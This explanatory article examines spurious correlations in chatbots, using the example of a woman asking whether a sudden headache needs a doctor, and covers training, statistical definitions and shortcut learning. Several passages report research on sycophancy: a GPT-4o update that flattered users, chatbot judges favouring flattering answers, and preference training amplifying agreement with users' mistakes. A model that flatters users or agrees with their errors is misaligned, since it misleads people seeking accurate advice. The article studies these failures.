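# Spurious correlations in chatbots and the danger of relying on them in decisions

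## How a chatbot turns patterns in text into advice

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are statistical models of text with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model on an enormous collection of writing. During training, the model picks up which words and features tend to occur together. These patterns account for most of a chatbot's usefulness and some of its errors. A spurious correlation is, roughly, a pattern that a model uses although it has no bearing on the question. It does little harm if a person's favourite colour shifts the model's guess about their job, but if a patient's apologetic tone shifts the advice on whether to go to hospital, someone who should go may stay at home.

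In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 15% said they use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A woman making that decision might type: "Sorry to bother you with this. I've had a sudden, terrible headache since lunch and my neck feels stiff. Should I see a doctor or sleep on it?" A doctor would disregard the apology, which has no medical meaning, and focus on the sudden onset and the stiff neck, which together can be signs of bleeding around the brain.

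### From the question to the reply

The chatbot's software first joins her message to other text, such as standing instructions from the company and anything she wrote earlier in the conversation. It then splits the combined text into tokens, which are often whole common words and sometimes pieces of rare ones. It converts each token into a list of numbers. The model combines these lists through many layers of arithmetic and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

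If the reply so far reads "You should", the model might give "seek" a probability of 60% and "rest" 3%. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. The program has no separate table of triage rules to consult unless a developer has connected one; the advice to seek emergency care appears because those tokens were probable. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some search the web. The same procedure produces the intermediate text, and the software adds search results to the text as more tokens.

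The apology and the stiff neck therefore enter the calculation in the same form. How much each affects the answer depends on the numbers set during training.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models make errors because developers fit them to the distribution of language, meaning the relative frequency of different pieces of text. On this analysis, the errors would arise even in a model that did not work word by word. The paper therefore differs from the common description of chatbots as autocomplete, which it considers a label that explains little, since people also produce one word at a time when they speak.

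### What each stage of training rewards

Commercial developers publish only outlines of how they train their models, so a fully documented model is a better guide to the process. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. Training the larger model took about 56 days. Roughly 47 of those were spent on the base model, mostly on pretraining, the first stage.

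In pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the next token in a passage, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers and other sources. The training score measures only how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true or whether a piece of advice ever helped anyone. Kalai and colleagues show that even a model trained on error-free text would produce errors, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that it could learn. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all plausible but wrong.

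A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer them by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a good response. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which describes how the previous Olmo generation was trained, gives the objective as next-token prediction, the same as in pretraining. Training still rewards text that resembles the examples, which are now exemplary answers. For ChatGPT, humans or existing models write these "ideal responses", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model probably learns at this stage to answer a question about a headache in the familiar way, with a sympathetic line, some warning signs and a suggestion to seek care.

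Preference training then moves the model towards answers that raters prefer, whether the raters are people or other models. In one common form, the developer takes two replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the model to favour the chosen one. In another, the developer trains a second model to predict the raters' judgements and uses its predictions to train the chatbot. OpenAI says its own signals are meant to reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

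The answers raters like are only partly the ones that are right. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the model that predicts their judgements learns the same preference. OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people and validated their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, within days of release. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the failure, and that the click signal had probably contributed. Before launch, the automated tests had generally looked good, and the users who tried the update had seemed to like it.

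Models newer than GPT-4o still tend to agree too readily. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found excessive agreement in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude what to do, and in 25% of those about relationships. These percentages are approximate because an automated grader judged the conversations. In a stress test on relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed excessively half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. For the woman with the headache, the worry is that a chatbot would go along with her hint that she might sleep on it.

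Recent models, including Olmo 3, also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule checks the result, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. This is a much firmer standard than whether someone likes the answer. But it is harder to settle by rule whether her headache needs a doctor tonight, so training for questions like hers has to rely more on example answers and ratings.

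### Correlation, in counts

Two features are correlated when the presence of one changes how often the other turns up. Take an invented collection of 1,000 passages in which somebody describes a headache and somebody else gives advice:

| The description | Advice: urgent care | Advice: anything else | Total | Share urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains "sudden" | 150 | 50 | 200 | 75% |
| does not contain "sudden" | 80 | 720 | 800 | 10% |
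| contains "sorry to bother you" | 8 | 92 | 100 | 8% |
| does not contain "sorry to bother you" | 222 | 678 | 900 | 25% |
| all passages | 230 | 770 | 1,000 | 23% |

Without a correlation, the share of urgent advice would be about 23% in every row. It is 75% where the description contains "sudden", so the word and the advice are positively correlated. The apology has a weaker, negative correlation with urgent advice, perhaps because people in this collection who apologise for asking tend to be writing about small complaints. Both correlations are calculated the same way, regardless of the reason for them.

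Nobody has to write a rule for a model to use either link. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually came next, so a confident wrong prediction costs a great deal and a confident right one almost nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to urgent advice when the description contains "sudden". Its average penalty on those 200 passages is

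−0.75 ln *q* − 0.25 ln(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *q* is exactly 0.75. The procedure that lowers the penalty thus pulls the model's probability towards the frequency in the text. A model that ignored the wording and always said 23% would pay an average of 0.539 over the whole collection. One that took account of "sudden" would pay 0.373. One that took account only of the apology would pay 0.531, a small gain, but training pursues small gains as well. The result is a slight change in a great many numbers, and a programmer who went looking for a line that reads "if the patient apologises, lower the urgency" would not find it.

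A real model uses the whole message rather than one word at a time. This helps because "sudden" together with a stiff neck can count for more than either alone, and a good model may learn that an apology adds nothing once the symptoms are known. But hardly any long message has an exact match in the training text, so the model can rarely look up an answer. Its reply has to draw on passages that resemble the message in some ways, which may not be the ways that matter for the advice.

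Researchers have found that language models sometimes rely on how often a statement appears in text when the task calls for something else. In natural language inference, a standard test, a model must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which models sometimes relied on whether the hypothesis had appeared in their pretraining text, when they should have relied on the premise. Those models are several generations old, so the finding illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often current chatbots make the same mistake.

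### Informing, recommending and screening

The harm from an error of this kind depends on how people use the answer. A chatbot can inform a person, for instance by explaining which illnesses can come with a stiff neck. It can recommend an action, such as going to hospital tonight. An organisation can also use it to screen cases in bulk. For example, a clinic could run every patient message through a model and have nurses open those with the highest urgency scores first.

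People more often say they use chatbots for health information than for help with a decision. In Pew's June survey, 25% of US adults used chatbots to find out what was causing symptoms and 20% to understand lab results, while 15% wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor. Overall, 34% gave at least one of the eight health reasons listed. Almost all of these users found the information at least somewhat helpful, though this measures their satisfaction rather than the information's accuracy. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years before.

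Anthropic's guidance study sampled one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and tried to identify those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. About 6% qualified. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% about careers and 11% about personal finance. Claude's users are a small and unrepresentative group. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 6% of US adults reported using it, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Still, the topics look similar in studies of ChatGPT. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that health (20.8%) and finance (15.7%) were the most common topics when people treated ChatGPT as an adviser. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that health was prominent in personal conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, the four countries it covers.

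The six per cent figure leaves out most decisions at work. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran with outside researchers, Stanford University's SALT Lab examined Claude conversations from April and May 2026. It found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The two figures are compatible because someone who has Claude draft a contract is not asking for personal advice. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction themselves, and they usually adapted the output before using it.

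A chatbot that makes a recommendation, rather than just giving information, weighs the evidence for the user. If it gives the woman with the headache a list of warning signs, she can compare the list with her own symptoms, a leaflet or a nurse's opinion. If it gives her a recommendation, she cannot see whether the apology affected it. In practice the two overlap, since a list that opens with sudden headaches is already partly a recommendation.

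When a chatbot screens messages, the patient never sees her score, so she can't spot a mistake and question it. The same bias affects everyone who writes the way she does. If an apology wrongly moved even one message in fifty down the queue, a clinic with 5,000 messages would have 100 patients waiting longer than they should. The nurses would notice only if they also read the messages at the bottom.

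Anthropic's pilot, where only research statistics were at stake, shows how such errors can go unnoticed. The researchers wrote a question, and Claude answered it for each of roughly 250,000 conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers received only categories and percentages. Wrong answers were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Some questions that had worked well on a public set of mostly casual chats produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

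## What makes a correlation spurious

In the invented collection of 1,000 headache passages, the apology was correlated with less urgent advice and the word "sudden" with more urgent advice. Most readers would call the first correlation spurious and trust the second. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed several definitions of "spurious", and a correlation can be spurious under one definition and genuine under another.

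### In statistics

The International Encyclopedia of Statistical Science, under *Spurious Correlation*, traces the term back to at least 1897, when the British statistician Karl Pearson applied it to correlations that arithmetic creates. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, a textbook by Udny Yule, gives an example. Someone measures three bones from many skeletons and groups the measurements in threes at random, so that no real link remains between them. They then divide the first and second measurements in each group by the third. The two ratios are correlated, because a large third bone makes both of them small. If *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the coefficients of variation (each measurement's standard deviation divided by its mean), the correlation is about

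*v*₃² / √((*v*₁² + *v*₃²)(*v*₂² + *v*₃²)),

which comes to 0.5 when all three are equal. Commenting on a published result of this type, Pearson wrote that part of the correlation was "solely due to his arithmetic", as Brett (2004) quotes him.

A spurious correlation can also come from a common cause. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Problems of causal analysis in the social sciences*, describes the usual test: roughly, a correlation is spurious if it vanishes once a third variable is held constant. Suppose a doctor reads the 1,000 passages and sorts the complaints into serious and minor ones:

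| Complaint | Apology | Passages | Urgent advice | Share urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| serious | yes | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| serious | no | 333 | 222 | 67% |
| minor | yes | 88 | 0 | 0% |
| minor | no | 567 | 0 | 0% |

Across the whole collection, people who apologised got urgent advice 8% of the time, compared with 25% for people who didn't. The difference disappears among people with equally serious complaints. It arose only because the people who apologised were less likely to have serious complaints.

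This test can also mislead. Bleeding around the brain causes a terrible headache, which makes people go to hospital. Among people with equally bad headaches, those with a bleed might be no more likely to go, so the correlation between bleeding and going to hospital would vanish too, even though bleeding causes people to go. The arithmetic is the same in both examples, so distinguishing them requires knowing what causes what. Simon (1954), in *Spurious Correlation*, therefore required assumptions about the wider system as well as extra variables. He counted a correlation as genuine if the two original variables were causally related in that system.

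Chance also produces spurious correlations. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the moon's phase and air quality, which may correlate in one sample but not in the next. Measurements taken over time are a well-known source of spurious correlations. *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) examines pairs of waves a quarter of a cycle out of step. Such waves have no correlation over a full cycle, but over a short stretch they can rise and fall together almost perfectly.

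### Changing a detail that should not matter

If a program only has to predict, a correlation that is not causal can be enough. Bell and Wang point out that the moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tides fairly well. Shining lamps on the sea would not change the tides, but that may not matter to someone who only wants a forecast.

Machine-learning researchers therefore often look at how a model behaves instead of asking what causes what in the world. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe a spurious correlation informally as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter. Their formal requirement is called counterfactual invariance. Let *X* be the text, *f* the model's prediction, and *Z* the attribute that should not matter. *X*(*z*) is the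 text as it would have been if *Z* had taken the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. The model is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′,

leaving aside cases that have zero probability. For the woman with the headache, *Z* is whether she apologises, and the model passes if it rates her message as equally urgent with and without the apology. A counterfactual test makes this comparison on real inputs: the tester changes one detail that should not matter and checks whether the answer changes. It covers only the details that somebody thought to change.

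A model can also pass every invariance test and still be useless. A chatbot that tells everyone to go to hospital would pass because it ignores apologies, but it ignores symptoms too. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should alter the right answer. If the woman's message described a mild, familiar headache and no stiff neck, the advice should become less urgent.

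Another approach is to call a correlation spurious if it does not survive distribution shift, meaning a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Veitch and colleagues describe how such a correlation can get into the data, for example through a common cause, as with the apology, or through selection. Suppose a developer trains a model only on films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only if they are excellent. The model will learn that horror films are good and will overrate ordinary ones.

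Veitch and colleagues prove a connection between the two approaches when the causal relationships stay fixed but the common causes or the selection vary. Under certain conditions, the invariant model that performs best on the training data also performs best among invariant models in the new setting. But a model that uses the spurious correlation may well beat it in the original setting, which is where ordinary test scores come from.

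The mathematics does not determine which attribute *Z* should represent. Veitch and colleagues leave that choice to the analyst, since using a film's genre to predict its rating may be reasonable for one purpose but not for another.

### Whether every single-word cue is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much stricter view. They argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the right label is spurious. A competent reader works out the meaning from words in combination, so in a fair test of understanding no word should give the answer away by itself. For a yes-or-no label *y* and any single feature *x*ᵢ, such as the presence of a word, they require

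*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5.

Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually goes with praise, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence.

The paper also shows how easily a dataset can fail this standard. Suppose that when people writing reviews for a dataset think of a negative one containing "amazing", they discard it with probability *r* and start again. The share of positive reviews among those with the word is then 1/(2 − *r*), which is one half if they discard none of these negative reviews and two thirds if they discard half. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not change the imbalance, but makes it easier to detect.

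On this view, the word "sudden" is as spurious as the apology. A model that reacted to it in "there was nothing sudden about it" would be making a mistake.

Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that such links differ. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may be correlated with a positive review, "pizza" because the reviewers happen to like it. Replacing "pizza" with "film" would leave the sentence positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would not. It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

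He works this out in a toy model where half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly the food is linked to whether a review is positive, and the share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.6, that share is 80%, against 20% for sushi. Among people who prefer sushi, α is negative, so a model that has learned to treat "pizza" as a sign of praise misclassifies reviews. The link between "delicious" and praise would break only if the word changed its meaning.

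The toy model also has a case where no word predicts the verdict by itself. If "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in praise and in criticism, then so are "delicious" and "disappointing", since half the praise takes the form "wasn't disappointing". The data then meet the strict standard, but changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses the verdict, and a model that ignored the change would be wrong. Eisenstein concludes that a feature must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that this correlation alone doesn't make it spurious. Identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

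The two papers partly address different questions. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a machine understands language, and they accept that "amazing" is useful to anyone who only wants to sort reviews. A person asking about a headache wants good advice, so Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for chatbots. It allows a model to give weight to "sudden" as long as the model also takes the surrounding words into account.

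*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label depends on but that do not determine it on their own. It argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. The word "not" is an example. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* reports that in some datasets written by paid online workers, negation words occur with contradictions more often than they do in natural text. A model that treats every "not" as a contradiction has learned a bad rule, but it should not ignore the word either, because the label can depend on it.

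### What researchers usually mean

Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 used a causal definition. They sorted the papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation, and some papers gave more than one. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation does not carry over to new data. Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it does harm (80), and that a human would not use it (53).

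All four objections can apply to one error. In 2018 Zech and colleagues tested whether a model could detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position was correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The token is irrelevant to whether a patient has pneumonia, relying on it would fail at a fourth hospital, no doctor would diagnose that way, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient.

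The objections do not always apply together. Bell and Wang note that people direct a lot of online abuse at minority groups, so the correlation between abuse and mentions of these groups is real and stable. But a filter that relies on it will still remove harmless posts containing the word "gay". Human-likeness is also a doubtful standard, because people use bad cues themselves and developers often want a system that outperforms people. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation counts as spurious depends more on what developers or users expect of the model than on the data.

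A workable definition for a chatbot that gives advice is that a correlation is spurious if the model uses it even though it is irrelevant to the question or does not hold where the model is used. These are the two most common objections to using a correlation. Harm needs separate treatment, because acting on a relevant and reliable correlation can still be unfair.

### Four questions to ask of a link

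In practice, it helps to break the definition into four questions: does the link hold in text, does it hold in the world, does it add anything to the other evidence in this case, and is it fair to use? The link adds something exactly when including the feature changes the probability of the answer, given all the other evidence. In the table of serious and minor complaints, the apology adds nothing because it leaves that probability unchanged.

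Some language models, when told that a man likes yellow and asked for his job, have answered that he drives a school bus. The words appear together in text because American school buses are yellow, but there is no obvious reason why the colour of the buses should affect the drivers' favourite colours. Even if it did, knowing that a man likes yellow would barely help anyone guess his job. Suppose one worker in 500 drives a school bus, and drivers are twice as likely as other people to like yellow. A man who likes yellow would then have about a 1 in 250 chance of being a driver. The mistake is harmless in a guessing game, but an employer who sorted applicants by favourite colour would be treating them arbitrarily.

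Doctors often record smoking and drug use in the same part of a patient's notes, and smokers are more likely than other people to use drugs. This correlation is real, but its usefulness depends on the question. The number of smokers at a clinic can help a researcher estimate how many of its patients use drugs. But if a nurse asks a chatbot whether a particular patient's notes record drug use, smoking is irrelevant, and models have wrongly inferred drug use from smoking in clinical notes. It would be wrong and unfair to enter drug use in the patient's record on that basis when the nurse can ask the patient, since the entry may affect how doctors later treat their pain.

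Bell and Wang point out that most nurses in the world are women, so the link between "she" and "nurse" is true and would survive most shifts in the data. A chatbot should use it when someone asks what share of nurses are women. In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was running late", the link makes the nurse a slightly better guess for "she", but it adds nothing if an earlier sentence says that the doctor is a woman and was stuck in traffic. When a student wants career advice, her sex is no reason to suggest nursing over medicine, however accurate the statistics. Veitch and colleagues note that for attributes such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance amounts to an existing standard called counterfactual fairness. A chatbot that meets this standard would give the student the same advice if she were a man.

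Hospital staff take portable X-ray machines to patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department. A model that could tell from an image which machine took it would therefore have evidence of how ill the patient was. By Simon's definition this correlation is genuine, because the illness causes the choice of machine. It could reasonably help a hospital predict which patients will need intensive care. But a doctor who asks whether an image shows pneumonia wants to know about the lungs, and already knows that the patient is in bed. A model that relied on the machine would tend to miss pneumonia in people who walked in, and would raise false alarms at a hospital that used portable machines for everyone. This would be unfair to the patients it misses, even if the model's average score looked good.

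### Hallucination, social bias and sycophancy

The term "spurious correlation" describes how a model arrives at an answer, while "hallucination" describes the answer itself, a plausible but false statement. The three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai were hallucinations, but they could have arisen without a misleading clue in the question. A spurious correlation can lead to true statements. If an apology makes a chatbot tell the woman that most headaches pass by themselves and that rest often helps, checking those statements would reveal no error, but she still gets worse advice because she was polite. If a chatbot reads that a patient smokes and wrongly reports that the notes record drug use, the result is both a spurious correlation and a hallucination.

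Social bias means systematically worse treatment of some group of people. The yellow and metal token examples are spurious correlations that involve no such group. Social bias can also occur without a spurious correlation. For example, a chatbot might favour patients with private insurance because a clinic instructed it to put them first. The two overlap when a model judges something by sex or ethnicity, or by a proxy such as a name, even though these have no bearing on it.

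Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If the woman is hoping to be sent to hospital and her apology makes the chatbot's advice less urgent, the chatbot is relying on a spurious correlation but is not being sycophantic. A chatbot that calls every poem wonderful is sycophantic, but it would pass any counterfactual test for spurious correlations because nothing in the poem affects its verdict. The two are harder to separate when the woman hints that she might wait until morning and the chatbot agrees. Her hint is not evidence of what is causing the headache, so a chatbot that lets it lower the urgency is using an irrelevant clue and pleasing her at the same time.

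## Why training teaches shortcuts

Training lowers a model's average error, so it gives weight to any feature that helps predict the answer, even one as weak as the apology in the headache passages. A rule built on a feature that is irrelevant to the question is a shortcut. It scores well on familiar cases but fails when the feature no longer predicts the answer.

### A smoker who denies using drugs

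Suppose a developer trains a model to tell from a patient's notes whether the patient uses drugs. Half of the patients in the training data do. The notes mention smoking or drinking for 90% of the drug users and 10% of the non-users. Each patient's notes also state truthfully whether the patient uses drugs, for example "denies any drug use". But doctors phrase this statement in many ways, and the model reads it correctly only 80% of the time.

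The model now receives the notes of a smoker and reads the statement as a denial. Its conclusion is easiest to work out in odds, meaning the probability that the patient uses drugs divided by the probability that he does not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the two cues are independent among drug users, and also among non-users, each one adds its own amount to the log-odds:

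1. Before any cue, drug users and non-users are equally common. The odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0.
2. Smoking or drinking is nine times as common in drug users' notes (90% against 10%), which adds ln 9 = 2.20.
3. The model reads a denial in 80% of non-users' notes and, by mistake, in 20% of drug users' notes. A denial is therefore four times as common among non-users, which subtracts ln 4 = 1.39.
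4. The total is 0.81. The odds are *e*^0.81 = 2.25, and the probability is 2.25 / 3.25 = 69%.

So the model classes the patient as a drug user. The 69% probability is correct for patients from the training collection. Among 1,000 of them, 130 have notes that mention smoking or drinking and that the model reads as denying drug use. Of those 130, 90 (69%) are drug users whose notes the model has misread, and 40 are non-users.

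A clinic then starts using the model. Only 10% of its patients use drugs, and 60% of the non-users smoke or drink. The share of drug users who smoke or drink is still 90%.

| | Training collection | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before any cue | 1 | 1/9 |
| Notes mention smoking or drinking | × 9 | × 1.5 |
| Model reads a denial | × 1/4 | × 1/4 |
| Resulting odds | 2.25 | 1/24 |
| Probability of drug use | 69% | 4% |

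Among 1,000 of the clinic's patients, 450 fit the description. The model labels all 450 as drug users, but 432 of them do not use drugs.

Because ln 9 is larger than ln 4, smoking outweighs the statement whenever the two disagree, so the model's yes-or-no answer depends on smoking alone. That answer is correct for 90% of the training patients, whereas going by the statement alone would be correct for 80%. In the clinic, the smoking rule is correct for 45% of patients, while going by the statement would still be correct for 80%.

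Using the shortcut also lowers the training penalty. The average penalty is 0.693 with no cue, 0.500 with the statement alone, 0.325 with smoking alone and 0.252 with both, so training gives weight to both cues and more weight to smoking.

The error shrinks if the model reads more accurately. At 95% accuracy, a denial subtracts ln 19 = 2.94 and the smoker's probability falls to 32%. At 99% it falls to 8%. Both figures are still too high for the clinic, but the model now gives the right answer. The example is much simpler than a real model, which combines a huge number of cues, few of them independent.

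### Why exceptions count for little

In the training collection, 10% of the patients are exceptions to the smoking rule. Half of them are non-users who smoke or drink, and half are drug users who do neither. Suppose the model stopped relying on smoking and used the statement alone. Its accuracy on the exceptions would rise from 0% to 80%, but this would add only 8 percentage points to its average accuracy. On the other 90% of patients, its accuracy would fall from 100% to 80%, lowering the average by 18 points. The net effect would be a drop of 10 points, so training does not push the model toward this change. In the clinic, however, exceptions are 55% of the patients.

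As with the film reviews containing "amazing", more data of the same kind would not help. The developer would have to collect more exceptions or count each one more heavily.

A mathematical analysis by Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, shows how the size of a group affects what a neural network learns about it. They studied a linear network, the simplest kind, on examples that fall into clusters. In one case they considered, the clusters lie in unrelated directions. The weight that the trained network gives to the direction of cluster *k* then has the size

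*w*ₖ = *π*ₖ*m*ₖ / (*s* + *π*ₖ*m*ₖ²),

where *π*ₖ is the cluster's share of the examples, *m*ₖ is its distance from the origin, and *s* is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 45% of the examples each and two with 5% each, all at distance 1. If *s* is 0.5, the large clusters get a weight of 0.47 and the small ones 0.09. If *s* is 0.001, all four get nearly 1. Rare examples thus lose influence when the examples within each group vary a lot, as they do in ordinary language.

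Lim and colleagues also note that a network can fit its rare training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new examples of the same kind. Low training error therefore does not show that the network has learned to handle the exceptions.

### Easy features come first

Networks also learn some features faster than others. In the theory that Lim and colleagues use, which describes very wide networks, each feature has a number λ that sets its speed. After training for a time *t*, the share of the error that remains for that feature is

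*e*^(−ηλ*t*),

where η is the size of the training steps. Suppose λ is five times as large for a shortcut as for the feature that really determines the answer. When less than 1% of the error remains for the shortcut, 37% still remains for the other feature. In the linear network, features that come from larger groups have larger values of λ, so the shortcut that fits most examples is also the one that the network learns first.

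The same paper tests the idea on image classifiers. In one dataset, Waterbirds, the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear in front of water. The features with the largest λ concentrated on the background rather than the bird. Across the real datasets, shortcuts predicted the label less well than the proper features did but were easier for the network to pick up.

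In some experiments, networks never came to use the features that are slower to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used artificial data in which several features each predicted the answer perfectly. One straight cut separated the two classes along the simplest feature, while the others needed several cuts. The trained networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, and scrambling all the others didn't change their answers. They could have learned the more complex features, since networks of the same kind did so when the simplest was unavailable. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proved that if a spurious feature has little enough noise relative to its signal, it almost entirely determines the network's output on most examples.

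*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that some risk of shortcuts is almost inevitable. It proves that if a task has a core feature, one that truly determines the answer, and the model gets some but not all new cases right, then at least one shortcut related to that feature must exist. The theorem applies to nearly every real model, but it does not show how common the resulting errors are. It holds equally for a model that is wrong once in a million cases and one that is wrong half the time.

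Most of this theory concerns small networks or image classifiers, so it is indirect evidence about chatbots. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) comes closer because it trained models to predict the next token in artificial reasoning problems. In some problems, the value of one number hinted at the solution. Throughout training, the models skipped reasoning steps more often in these problems than in the full set. Fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers plant a correlation in the examples, test the same mechanism in larger language models.

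### What raters teach

In preference training, the model learns from judgements of whole answers, so its cues include features of the answer as well as the question. If the answers that raters choose tend to be long, neatly formatted or flattering, these features become signs of a "good" answer. The reward model, which developers train to predict raters' judgements, can also learn its own shortcuts.

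*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured these shortcuts by rewriting answers to have more of one feature while keeping them otherwise as similar as possible. The five features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In one example, a plain remark about healthy blood pressure became a claim that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". People compared 100 pairs of answers for each feature, with three judgements per pair. The researchers then gave the pairs to four reward models and to three chatbots acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

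The automated judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the comparisons. On average, the five features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's. People slightly disliked the padded and vague answers that the reward model tended to favour.

The bias may come from modest imbalances in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Either preference could be sensible, since lists may go with better organisation and technical terms with expertise. But a reward model that learns to reward the list or the jargon itself will also reward bad answers that contain them. The same thing happened in the smoking example, where a cue that worked in the training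 collection misled the model elsewhere.

The reward models were about as biased toward flattery as people were. The chatbots were more biased, choosing the flattering answer in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who use chatbots as raters may therefore introduce a preference for flattery that human raters would not have shown. All three chatbots now have successors, which may not show the same percentages.

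In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken hint to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

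They also worked out what training does with such a difference. In an idealised form of preference training, the new probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

*p*(*y*) *e*^(β*r*(*y*)),

where *p*(*y*) is its probability before this stage, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Training then adds β to the log-odds of agreement. If β is 1, the model agrees 40% of the time, and if β is 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If corrections score one point more and β is 1, agreement falls to 8%. A model that never agreed with the mistake in the first place would not start to do so.

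An experiment by Shapira and colleagues supported the prediction. They had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, depending on which answers the reward favours.

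Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second explanation matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. This would fit the flattering GPT-4o update, since the flattery was probably caused in part by users' clicks rating their own conversations.

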